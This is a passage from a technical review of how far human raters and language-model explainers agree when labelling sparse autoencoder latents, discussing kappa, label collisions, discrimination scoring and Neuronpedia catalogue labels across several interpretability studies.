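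Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, had people rate latents from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had people rate latents and neurons. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers graded interpretations that a language model had written. In *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators served as both explainer and scorer.

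| Study | People | What they did | Two people on the same latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 5 for one model, 7 for another | wrote a label if they could, then rated the latent Yes, Maybe or No | no |
| Marks and colleagues | members of a researchers' Slack channel | wrote a label, then rated the latent from 0 to 100 | not stated |
| *From Input to Output* | 2 | rated machine-written interpretations from 1 to 5 and chose one of three categories | yes, all 40 |
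| Jin and colleagues | 3 | wrote a label, then predicted from it where the latent is active | apparently all 30 |

### The ratings of 2024

A gated sparse autoencoder computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether its latents are as easy to interpret as those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They trained both kinds at three sites in each of five layers of Pythia-2.8B, which gives 30 combinations of site, layer and kind. Five raters each judged one latent from every combination, for a total of 150. The Gemma 7B comparison covered four layers, which gives 24 combinations. Six raters judged one latent from each combination and a seventh judged two from each, for a total of 192.

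The raters saw the latents in random order and did not know which dictionary, site or layer they came from, except that a debugging problem revealed when a Gemma latent came from an attention layer. For each latent, the rater decided whether some explanation fitted its behaviour, especially on the passages that activated it most strongly, and typed in the explanation if there was one. The rater then marked the latent as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable.

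The number of judgments equals the number of latents, so no latent had two raters. This makes it impossible to compute a kappa for the ratings or to compare two people's explanations of the same latent.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared each gated latent with an ordinary one from the same site and layer that the same rater had judged, so a strict rater would mark both down and the difference between them would remain. On a scale where No is 0, Maybe is 1 and Yes is 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers conclude that gated latents are at least comparable to the others.

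The study also tested whether some raters gave higher marks than others. The difference was significant for the two models together (p = 0.01) and for Gemma alone (p = 0.03), but not for Pythia (p = 0.13). The paper calls this weak evidence that the raters differed, and a sign that the task remains subjective. Every rater had the same mix of sites, layers and kinds, so the gaps do suggest that some were stricter than others. But the test can't detect other kinds of disagreement. It would find no difference between two raters who each said Yes to half of the latents, even if they chose opposite halves. Having a second rater repeat 30 of the 150 Pythia ratings would have added a fifth to the Pythia rating work and allowed at least a rough estimate of kappa.

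Marks and colleagues worked with a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. Their raters saw the tokens on which a latent was most active, the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the latent off, and passages with the active tokens shaded. The raters wrote a description of the latent and rated its interpretability and semantic complexity from 0 to 100. The table gives the mean interpretability ratings. The second and third rows cover the 30 neurons or latents with the largest estimated effect on a task.

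| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on a classifier of professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The appendix on these ratings reports only means, without the number of raters per latent or any measure of agreement. If several people rated each latent, one could compute an intraclass correlation from the raw data. Raters may use the 0 to 100 scale differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80.

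Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They note that a random sample of people would probably vary more. Any agreement figure from this group would therefore tend to overstate how much people in general agree.

Raters often described a latent by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked its grammar ("plural nouns"). DECODE's Missed Syntax category covers the same mistake in labels written by language models. This bias would make people look more consistent than they should, since two raters could both write "text about politics" for a latent that is active on plural nouns in political news.

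In the same paper, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier mostly learned gender. A person then went through the influential latents and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% for profession and fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance, for gender. One latent that was switched off was active on words about women and promoted "husband" and "née", while one that was kept was active on "nurse" and "RN".

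These two decisions look easy, and a second person would probably make them the same way even if she worded her labels quite differently, because she only has to notice whether a latent concerns gender. For a coarse question like this, people may agree much more on which latents to select than on what the latents mean. The opposite could hold for a question that depends on details.

### Two researchers and the same 40 interpretations

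*From Input to Output* introduces an agent, a language model with tools, that writes three statements about a latent. The first describes what activates the latent, the second what kind of words it promotes when the agent amplifies it, and the third how the two are related. For one latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the activating text is about tourism and the promoted words are destinations such as "Malibu" and "Puglia", so the third statement connects tourism to particular places. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the statements and also grades the third from 1 to 5, where 4 is a pass.

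Two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders rated the same 40 latents to check the machine's grades. Neither saw those grades or the other's ratings. The table compares their ratings of how plausible the third statement is, using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how two judges order the latents.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Same pass or fail decision |
|---|---|---|
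| Researcher 1 and researcher 2 | 0.865 | 37 of 40 |
| Machine and researcher 1 | 0.809 | 38 of 40 |
| Machine and researcher 2 | 0.777 | 37 of 40 |

The two researchers' pass decisions have a kappa of 0.826, which implies a chance agreement of 0.57. The 37 matches therefore aren't just the result of both researchers passing nearly everything.

The three rows also show how often each judge was the only one to dissent. The pairs disagree 3, 2 and 3 times, or 8 in all. A lone dissent on a yes or no question counts as a disagreement in two pairs, so the 8 disagreements come from 4 latents. The row counts imply that the machine dissented on one of these, researcher 1 on one and researcher 2 on two. All three judges agreed on the other 36. On this sample, the machine agreed with each researcher at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

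The three judges probably agree more on this sample than they would on ordinary latents, because the team chose the 40 latents to cover low, middle and high machine grades. As with the intraclass correlation, agreement is easier to reach when the items differ widely. Across the full set of 250 latents, the agent revised its statements until they passed or it ran out of attempts, and the average grade rose from 3.0 to 4.0, so many of the remaining decisions were borderline.

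The team had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade that full set without seeing DeepSeek's grades. The two models made the same pass decision on 80.4% of the connecting statements, with a rank correlation of 0.649. This is lower than the agreement between DeepSeek and the researchers, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is the poorer judge. The full set was harder to grade, and it favoured disagreement because the agent stopped revising a statement once DeepSeek passed it. A statement that DeepSeek graded slightly too generously would stay in the set as a pass, while one that it graded too harshly would go back for revision. The 95% interval around the researchers' 37 matches out of 40 with DeepSeek runs from about 80% to 97%, so the human comparison is also consistent with an agreement rate near 80%.

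A more basic limit for anyone interested in labels is that the researchers graded a machine's text and wrote none of their own. They also rated how well the first statement fits the activating text, which is the rating closest to a judgment on an ordinary label, but they don't report their agreement on it.

The researchers agreed less when they had to classify the latents themselves. They labeled a latent Equivalent if what activates it and what it promotes express the same concept, Shift if the two are different concepts with a supported link, and Break if there is no established link. They chose the same label for 70.0% of the latents (28 of 40), and their kappa of 0.576 implies a chance agreement of about 0.29.

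The chance agreement of 0.29 means that the two researchers used the three categories in different proportions, because raters who use three categories in the same proportions have a chance agreement of at least one third. Only one pattern of answers gives both 28 matches and a kappa that rounds to 0.576. In that pattern, one researcher chose the same relation in all 12 disagreements, and the other chose the same alternative in 11 of them. The first researcher used that relation for 19 or 20 of the 40 latents, and the second used it for only 7 or 8.

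So the two researchers disagreed systematically. They drew one boundary in different places, much as the DECODE experts differed over how strictly to separate well-explained latents from noisy ones. The published figures don't show which boundary, but the one between Equivalent and Shift is a plausible candidate. The team lists a latent that is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as Equivalent, and one that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" as Shift. Many readers would put both in the same category.

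This kind of disagreement is easier to fix than random error, since the two researchers could discuss a few examples and agree on a rule. Without a rule, it can change a paper's results. The team classified 215 latents, with a language model's help and their own review, and reports that 63.7% are Shift and 70.7% are either Shift or Break. If the two researchers disagreed about the boundary between Shift and another category, their counts of Shift would differ by 11 or 12 latents out of 40, or close to 30 percentage points. The finding that the two ends of a latent usually differ in meaning could then depend heavily on who classifies the latents.

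### Three annotators in place of GPT-5-mini

Jin and colleagues tested whether their training method for sparse autoencoders made the latents less interpretable. In their automatic test, an explainer reads 15 activating examples and writes a label of at most 30 words. GPT-5-mini then reads the label and 15 new passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is the share of the 15 predictions that are right.

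To validate this test, three annotators from the university, with high-school-level English, did the whole procedure by hand for 30 latents of Gemma 2 2B. They read the same activating examples as the explainer, wrote their own labels, and made predictions for the same new passages. Each annotator made 450 predictions, 15 per latent.

| | Predictions that match GPT-5-mini's | Predictions that differ | Correlation of scores |
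|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 12 | 0.74 |

The match rate is high, but the correlation is only moderate. Uneven categories, the usual reason to distrust a match rate, explain little of this difference. In the example Jin and colleagues print, five or six of the 15 test passages fit the label. If about a third of all test passages were activating, two judges answering at random in those proportions would match 56% of the time, and a match rate of 97.3% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.94.

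The correlation is lower because it measures whether the person and the machine agree on which latents score higher. The average score was about 0.92 for most of the dictionaries in the paper, or about 14 of 15 predictions right, so most latents scored well and their scores differed little. When the two judges answer a yes or no question differently, exactly one of them is right, which also moves their scores apart.

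An invented example with 30 latents shows the effect. The machine gets 15 predictions right on ten latents, 14 on another ten and 13 on the remaining ten. The person makes the same predictions except on one passage for each of ten latents.

| Machine's score | Person scores 15 | Person scores 14 | Person scores 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 13 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The two match on 440 of 450 predictions (97.8%), but the correlation between their scores is 0.74, the same figures as annotator 1's. The scores in the example span only two predictions, so a single differing answer moves a latent halfway across the range. If a few latents had scored 7 or 8, the same ten differences would have barely affected the correlation. The correlation also depends on where the differences fall, which is probably why annotator 3 has a much higher correlation than annotator 1 despite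 having one more differing prediction. With only 30 latents, the three correlations aren't reliably different from one another. The 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

Jin and colleagues compare each annotator only with GPT-5-mini, but their figures limit how much the annotators could have disagreed with one another. Annotators 1 and 2 differ from GPT-5-mini on 10 and 15 predictions, so they can differ from each other on at most 25, provided that all three worked on the same 30 latents. Under that assumption, any two of the annotators matched on at least 94% of their predictions.

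The raters seemed to agree strongly even though each worked from their own label, but the test is too easy to show that the labels had the same meaning. The two invented month labels from the first section would lead a scorer to the same answer on 92 to 94% of passages, although their meanings differ. Jin and colleagues' example has the same weakness. The explainer's label describes words for round or circular shapes, and one test passage mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing season. Someone who had written "the words 'round' and 'circular'" would expect the latent to be active there, but someone who had written "circular shapes" would not. The two labels would lead to nearly the same answers on the other 14 passages.

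When Jin and colleagues rechecked their scores with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, they changed the scorer but, as far as the description shows, kept the labels. The correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.94, 0.94, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.81 for the five training methods. In the human comparison, annotators both wrote the labels and made the predictions, and the correlations were 0.63 to 0.86. Some of the gap may therefore come from the annotators' labels rather than their predictions. Having the annotators also make predictions from the machine's labels would have separated the two effects.

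GPT-5's average scores for the five methods were 0.002 to 0.009 lower than GPT-5-mini's, but the methods ranked in the same order. The top three methods are only about 0.004 apart, so changing the judge shifts the scores by as much as the differences the test is supposed to detect.

### Judging a latent without a label

A person may give a latent a low score because its label is poor or because the latent has no clear pattern. None of the studies above can fully separate these causes, because they all score the latent through a label. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose propose tests that don't use labels in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2025), and compare the results with human judgments on similar tasks.

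One such test is intruder detection. The judge sees several passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. For a latent that is active on names of months, the judge might read four passages that mention March, June or October and one about plumbing. The judge doesn't have to describe the pattern. With five passages, a judge who sees no pattern will be right a fifth of the time.

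A person and a language model can take exactly the same test, which gives a cleaner comparison than one based on two different labels. Combined with an ordinary label score, the test also helps show where a failure occurred.

| | The label scores well | The label scores badly |
|---|---|---|
| Judges find the intruder | clear latent, adequate label | clear latent, poor label |
| Judges miss the intruder | the scorer may be using a cue that the judges don't notice | no pattern, or none that shows in the passages |

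The explainer causes the failures in the top right cell but usually not those in the bottom right, where a better explainer wouldn't help. DECODE found that most failures come from the dictionary, which implies that most badly explained latents belong in the bottom row. Its experts reached that view while looking at the explainers' phrases, so an intruder test on the same latents would be a useful independent check.

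People and models may both fail intruder detection on a latent with a clear function, such as 5546, which promotes "and" in several languages. If the intruder is a random passage, the test is also as lenient as detection on random text. Agreement on intruders shows that people and models detect some pattern in the same latents, but they may still describe it differently.

### Several people describing the same latent

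The most direct way to measure human agreement would be to have several people write free-text labels for the same latents and compare the labels. None of the studies described so far does this. The five and seven raters of Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote explanations for different latents, and Marks and colleagues report only the ratings.

Jin and colleagues come closest to having the data to compare human labels with each other and with a model's. If their three annotators covered the same 30 latents, as the number of predictions suggests, each latent has three human labels and one from a model, all based on the same 15 examples. They analysed only the predictions. Comparing the labels would mean reading six pairs for each latent, three between people and three between a person and the model. That makes 180 pairs, or three hours of work for each reader at a minute a pair. The comparison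 would show whether a model's label differs from a person's more than two people's labels differ from each other.

Evan Hernandez and colleagues collected human descriptions of about 20,000 units in image models for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the labelling method MILAN. Three people described each unit from the image regions that activated it most, so a researcher can measure how alike two people's wording usually is and use that as the standard for a machine's description. A cosine of 0.85 between two explainers' labels would be much easier to interpret alongside the cosine between two people's labels.

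## Identical labels on different latents

When two labellers give a latent the same label, the match proves little if both would have given that label to many other latents. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, independent researcher Jordan McCann counted how often several latents share a label. The study measures how far a label narrows down which latent it belongs to, which determines how informative a match is. It doesn't measure agreement itself, because each latent in it has only one label.

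### 722 latents and 235 labels

Marks and colleagues published short handwritten labels for latents of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, separate from the crowdworkers' ratings in the previous section. McCann describes the labels as written by an expert with access to each latent's full activation pattern, and says two latents "collide" if their labels are exactly the same string.

| Count | Value |
|---|---|
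| Latents | 722 |
| Different labels | 235 |
| Latents that share their label with another latent | 593 (82.1%) |
| Latents that share their label with at least nine others | 291 (40.3%) |
| Latents with the label "plural nouns" | 101 |
| Labels of three words or fewer | 527 (73.0%) |

McCann gives the average size of a group of latents with the same label as 3.07, but that is an average over labels, and 129 of the 235 labels occur only once. A latent picked at random will usually belong to a larger group. The average over latents, calculated from the group sizes McCann lists, is about 22.

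The total of 722 latents doesn't match McCann's counts of 470 from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which come to 746 after McCann removes one duplicate. The 24 missing latents can't change the result much. Even if each had a unique label, 79% of the 746 would still share a label with another latent.

The choice of latents matters more. Marks and colleagues labelled the latents that influence whether a model picks "has" or "have" after a phrase like "The girls that the teacher sees". Many of those latents track whether a noun is plural, so the label "plural nouns" was bound to come up often. A random sample of 722 latents would cover more subjects and probably share fewer labels. But a complete dictionary also contains the latents most similar to each one, and a small sample leaves most of these out. It therefore isn't clear whether 82.1% is too high or too low for whole dictionaries.

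### Descriptive resolution

McCann measures how much a set of labels reveals with a quantity called descriptive resolution, the mutual information between label and latent. Singling out one of N latents takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each question halves the candidates. If n latents share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits. Averaging this remainder over all latents and subtracting it from the total gives

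resolution = log₂ N − (1/N) × (sum over all labels of n × log₂ n)

For 722 latents, log₂ N is 9.50 bits. The table shows what some of the labels contribute.

| Label | Latents | Bits supplied | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| any label used once | 1 | 9.50 | 0 |
| "she" | 10 | 6.17 | 3.32 |
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 2.84 | 6.66 |
| average over all latents | | 6.65 | 2.85 |

The labels supply 70% of the bits needed to identify a latent. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to about seven (2^2.85) candidate latents per label. With only 235 labels, they could have supplied at most 7.88 bits (log₂ 235), even if the annotators had used every label equally often.

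These figures probably make the labels look less informative than they are in practice, because McCann pools two models and all their layers, while an analyst normally knows which dictionary she is looking at. The "plural nouns" latents are spread over 18 sites, where a site is one component of one layer (McCann calls them layers in the text but sites in the caption of the table that lists them). Within one site, the label covers five or six latents on average. Knowing the site doesn't help distinguish the ten "she" latents, since they are all at the same one.

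Counting exact strings has the opposite effect. The corpus contains 18 latents labeled "promotes plural verbs", 14 labeled "predicts plural verbs" and 9 labeled "promotes plural verb forms". A reader would treat these as one description of 41 latents, but McCann's method counts three separate descriptions. Merging them would raise the number of bits still needed by only about 0.09, but they show that one project can word the same idea in three ways.

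The annotators often knew more about a latent than they put in its label. They added notes to 70 latents, and 39 of these notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except". In their notes on the latents labeled "plural nouns", they mention algebra, scientific writing and several languages, so latents with identical labels can respond to quite different text.

Labels can have high resolution and still be wrong. For example, a labeller who wrote a different random word for every latent would reach the full 9.50 bits.

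### Why broad labels agree more often

Broad labels produce some agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. If two labellers assigned McCann's 235 labels in the same proportions without looking at the latents, they would match on about 3% of the latents, and two thirds of those matches would come from "plural nouns".

Kappa does not correct for how coarse the labels are. Suppose one pair of labellers sorts latents into two groups, "grammar" and "topic", while another pair chooses from 64 labels. In this invented comparison, each pair uses all its labels equally often, and its mismatches are spread evenly over the other labels. The last column gives the mutual information between the two labellers, which measures how much knowing one labeller's label reduces uncertainty about the other's.

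| Labels available | Agreement | Kappa | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.71 bits |
| 64 | 50% | 0.49 | 2.01 bits |

The pair with two labels looks far more reliable, but the other pair's labels jointly carry almost three times as much information about the latents. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of labels and how evenly the labellers used them.

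A single latent shows the same trade-off. Suppose one of the ten "she" latents is active only when "she" opens a sentence in a biography. Labellers A and B both write "she" when asked for a word or two. When asked for more detail, A notices the position and B notices the kind of text. The scores below are invented too. The detection score uses 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, and four of the random passages contain "she". The last column, explained below, shows the results of testing each label against the other nine "she" latents.

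| Label | Matches the other labeller's? | "She" latents it fits | Detection | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: "she" | yes | 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A: "'she' at the start of a sentence" | no | 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| B: "'she' in biographies" | no | 2 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Labellers A and B agree only on the broad label, which leaves ten candidate latents. Their detailed labels differ, although both are true and each leaves only two or three candidates. Asking labellers for more detail can therefore lower their agreement while making every label more useful.

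Real labels differ in this way too. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) compares labels that a model derives from a latent's direction with the labels on Neuronpedia. For one latent, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and *SAEVerbalizer* has "forever", the word on which the latent is consistently most active. For another, the labels are "Gu followed by letters or syllables" and "gu- prefix". Exact matching would count both pairs as disagreements, but only the labels in the first pair differ in what they cover.

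Labellers can also describe different aspects of a latent. Marks and colleagues labelled each latent by what activates it or by what it causes the model to predict. One person might then write "plural subjects" and another "promotes plural verbs" for the same latent, and both could be right.

### Testing a label against similar latents

McCann proves that if two latents have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages, detection scoring gives them the same score. The proof is correct but covers only latents that no description of their activating text could separate. The practical problem is that detection scoring tests a label against one latent at a time. The label "she" scores 0.98 for the invented latent and would score about as well for the other nine, even though the ten activate on different text.

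Random passages show that a label is too broad only if the thing it describes is common. They would count against "plural nouns" for a latent that is active on plural nouns only in algebra, but hardly against "she" for a latent that is active on only some uses of that word, because "she" is less common.

McCann's proposed discrimination score works as follows:

1. Find the latents whose activity overlaps most with that of the latent being tested. McCann suggests eight.
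2. For each neighbour, draw pairs of passages, one that activates only the tested latent and one that activates only the neighbour. McCann suggests four pairs.
3. Give a scorer the label and ask how likely each passage is to activate the latent.
4. Compute the share of pairs in which the tested latent's own passage gets the higher probability.

A label that fits both latents equally well should score about 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1. In the example above, "she" can't separate the invented latent from any of the other nine. A's label can't separate it from the two others that the label also fits, and B's label can't separate it from one, assuming the scorer is right in all other cases.

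McCann did not run the test on any labels, and some details need work. The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a scorer that gives both passages the same probability would push a shared label's score below 0.5. If the tested latent is active wherever its neighbour is, no passage activates only the neighbour, and the pair can't be built. McCann estimates that the test takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, which seems too high, since eight neighbours with four pairs each make 64 passages and EleutherAI's detection test used 70 per latent.

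EleutherAI's 2024 experiment with passages from similar latents is the closest thing to a trial run. Repeating it with McCann's rule that each passage must activate only one of the two latents would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from broad labels and how much from overlapping passages.

McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. The score of a "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.95 to 0.009, while a unique label that scores barely above chance would keep its 0.55. A labeller could avoid the penalty by adding any extra word to the label, so this correction seems much less useful than the discrimination score.

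### Machine-written labels

McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat across latents at least as often as human ones, because explainers are given fewer activations and are under pressure to score well on detection. The study generated no machine labels to test this. The argument about pressure is also weak for the pipelines described earlier, in which the explainer writes its label before anyone scores it. An explainer that writes whole phrases will seldom produce the same string twice, so counting exact matches could find few repeated labels even if the labels were vague.

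He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *SAEExplainer*, comparing labels for 2,000 latents in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% of latent pairs whose directions were least alike and counted how many had labels among the 10% most similar, as judged by an embedding model. If labels were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10%. For 300 latents, they also had a language model write ten texts from each label and counted how many strongly activated the latent.

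| Labeller | Dissimilar latents with very similar labels | Texts that activate the latent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 15.9% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Neuronpedia) | 6.7% | 55.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 3.7% | 58.4% |

SAEExplainer is a model that He and colleagues trained to prefer labels whose texts activate the latent. This feedback penalizes broad labels, so the training pushed the model towards more detailed ones.

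Oddly, GPT-4o mini's 15.9% is worse than unrelated labels would score. Some pairs with very different directions may still concern the same subject, since two latents can push the model towards opposite choices on one topic. All three labellers were given the same pairs, however, so the ranking should hold. The measure also compares each labeller's labels only with one another, so it can't show how many are near-duplicates. The comparison included no human labels, so McCann's expectation remains untested.

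The gap between GPT-4o mini and Claude suggests that explainers differ in how broadly they describe things, which matters for agreement. One printed example, latent 1943, comes from the dictionary that DECODE used. Neuronpedia's default label for it is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", while SAEExplainer's label names the Dart programming language and its core library. He and colleagues picked the example to show their method's strength, and they print one test text for each label. The text written from the Dart label activated the latent more strongly than any passage in Neuronpedia's records. The text written from Neuronpedia's label, a note about an HTML template, did not activate it.

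## Public catalogue labels reused and rechecked by later studies

Neuronpedia's label for latent 1943, which He and colleagues found too broad, is one of many that anyone can look up instead of writing their own. Researchers who do so rely on an explainer they didn't choose and a prompt they may never have read. Several later studies have tested such labels or written new ones for the same latents, and their results suggest how changing the explainer might affect an analysis that uses catalogue labels.

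### Who wrote the labels

A catalogue page for a latent lists one or more labels, the passages on which the latent is most active, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and how often it is active. Neuronpedia's page for latent 15291 in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B also shows that GPT-4o mini wrote the label with the prompt type oai_token-act-pair. An account called @bot requested it, which suggests an automatic run over the whole dictionary. The latent comes from Llama Scope, a collection of dictionaries trained by a different group, OpenMOSS.

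The passages on that page come from a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A latent that is active on one token in a million would have about three activating examples in Neuronpedia's sample. The explainer was probably given only this sample, in which case it generated the label from those three examples.

Neuronpedia describes the prompt type oai_token-act-pair as OpenAI's 2023 method for neurons, modified by Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, to support newer models. Neuronpedia's np_max-act-logits imitates the method Anthropic used to label latents in its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence one another and the model's output. It gives the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the most active token and the ten tokens that the latent promotes most. Neuronpedia's blog, *The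 Residual Stream*, announced it as a fix for problems with the existing method. The Gemini labels use np_acts-logits-general, which gives few instructions and which Neuronpedia recommends for models at least as capable as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer explainers therefore often come with newer prompts, which confounds the effects of explainer and prompt, as in DECODE.

A latent can carry several labels. The table shows the pairs on three pages, whose labels may come from one explainer or two.

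| Tokens the latent promotes | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| "model", "models", "modeling" | phrases or sentences that include the word "model" | references to various types of models |
| "rundown", "breakdown", "synopsis" | written explanations or descriptions within a text | references to documents or transcripts |
| "model", "Versions", "maker" | references to different models or versions of products | references to different models of a product |

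The first, second and last pairs of labels come from Neuronpedia. In the first pair, one label describes a word and the other a kind of thing, so only the label for the word would cover "model behaviour". The second pair differs more. The promoted tokens suggest that the latent predicts an upcoming summary, which fits "written explanations" better than "documents or transcripts". The labels in the last pair mean the same. The second label in the first pair is also close to both of them, although the two pairs describe different latents.

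One Neuronpedia page shows labels from two explainer models given the same type of prompt, though for a neuron in GPT-2 small instead of a latent. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the neuron as responding to words that indicate personal names or locations. GPT-5, which a user ran later, labelled it as responding to mentions of a particular NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. Both labels could be partly right, since neurons are often active in unrelated contexts. The page gives no score for either.

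### An Italian latent labelled as researchers' names

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several poor labels while testing whether classifiers built on latents beat classifiers built on a model's raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports no consistent advantage for latents across 113 yes-or-no datasets. For each dataset, the researchers also looked for the single latent that best separated the two classes, among the 128 whose average activation differed most between them. They used a dictionary of 131,000 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, chosen for an earlier experiment partly because Neuronpedia has labels for it. But they had GPT-4o write new labels for the selected latents, so the mistakes in the next table are GPT-4o's and may not appear in Neuronpedia's catalogue.

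| What the dataset separates | Latent | AUC | GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy from other countries | 50817 | 0.989 | names of researchers and scientific authors |
| the United Kingdom from other countries | 100153 | 0.978 | professional roles, locations and organisations |
| clickbait from other headlines | 78823 | 0.967 | events, activities or items in particular settings |

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude from the AUC of 0.989 that latent 50817 is active on Italian concepts and that its label is incorrect. The label may still accurately describe the passages GPT-4o was given. If the strongest activating examples were mostly author lists from scientific papers, full of Italian surnames, an explainer could easily describe the lists without mentioning the nationality. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't print the passages. The AUC covers only one dataset, so it doesn't show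 whether the latent also activates on, for example, Spanish authors.

Latent 105150 separates human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o labelled it "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but when Kantamneni and colleagues looked at its activating examples on Neuronpedia, they saw mostly full stops and other punctuation. So they checked how the texts ended, and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The latent was picking up this flaw in the dataset, which the wrong label would have hidden.

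By chance, the paper also contains labels from two explainers for two latents, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the labels for another experiment.

| Latent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 122774 | living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments | specific rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlors |
| 78823 | places, attractions and experiences, particularly in travel and tourism | events, activities or items in particular locations or settings |

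The two labels for latent 122774 agree, except that GPT-4o's is slightly broader, and neither mentions that the latent responds most strongly to English. It detects the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text (AUC 0.99) but much less well in French translations (AUC 0.64). When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was less active on every translation than on the English, and not active at all on the French. If the explainers saw only English passages, this is a shared error of the kind discussed earlier, which agreement can't reveal.

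Kantamneni and colleagues also used labels to choose latents. They asked OpenAI's o1 to rank the eight latents in the living-room classifier by the relevance of their labels, hoping to discard latents that would mislead the classifier on French text. o1 ranked latent 122774 first and latent 51330, labelled as laboratory equipment and materials, last. But latent 51330 had the highest AUC of the eight on the French test, at 0.648. The researchers suspect either a poor label or a quirk of the test set, but they did not investigate further.

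### Default labels and newer explainers

He and colleagues provide the largest comparison of catalogue labels from different explainers. Besides the layer of Llama 3.1 8B discussed earlier, they tested five others, with 300 latents in each. For texts written from the labels, the table shows the percentage that activated the labelled latent at more than half of its highest activation recorded by Neuronpedia.

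| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

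In the first four rows, the Claude and GPT-5 labels score far better than the default ones and about the same as each other. SAEExplainer's lead is less surprising because He and colleagues trained it on much the same test. The paper doesn't report whether Claude and GPT-5 used the same prompt type as the default labels, so some of their advantage may come from the prompt. Gaps of one or two points mean little, because the paper reports a different score for GPT-5 on layer 15 of Llama (52.5) in a separate significance test.

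The results for Gemma 2 27B look different, with GPT-5 behind the default labels on one layer and barely ahead on the other. He et al. attribute the default labels for all three models to GPT-4o mini, but I doubt this is true of the 27B model. They trained a separate version of SAEExplainer for each layer, starting from the default labels. All six of its example labels printed for the 27B model begin with "The neuron fires on", and none of the eleven for the other two models do. Most likely, the default labels for the 27B model already had this form, so another explainer or prompt wrote them. If so, "default" labels in the same catalogue were produced in different ways for different dictionaries.

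The newer explainers improved the labels mainly as descriptions of what activates a latent. He and colleagues also amplified each latent while the model generated text, then had a judge use the label to pick that text out of three sets. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the judge was right for 62.7% of the default labels and 63.3% of the labels by Claude and GPT-5. On the other Gemma 2 9B layer and the two Llama layers, the judge's accuracy was 1 to 7 percentage points higher with the newer labels.

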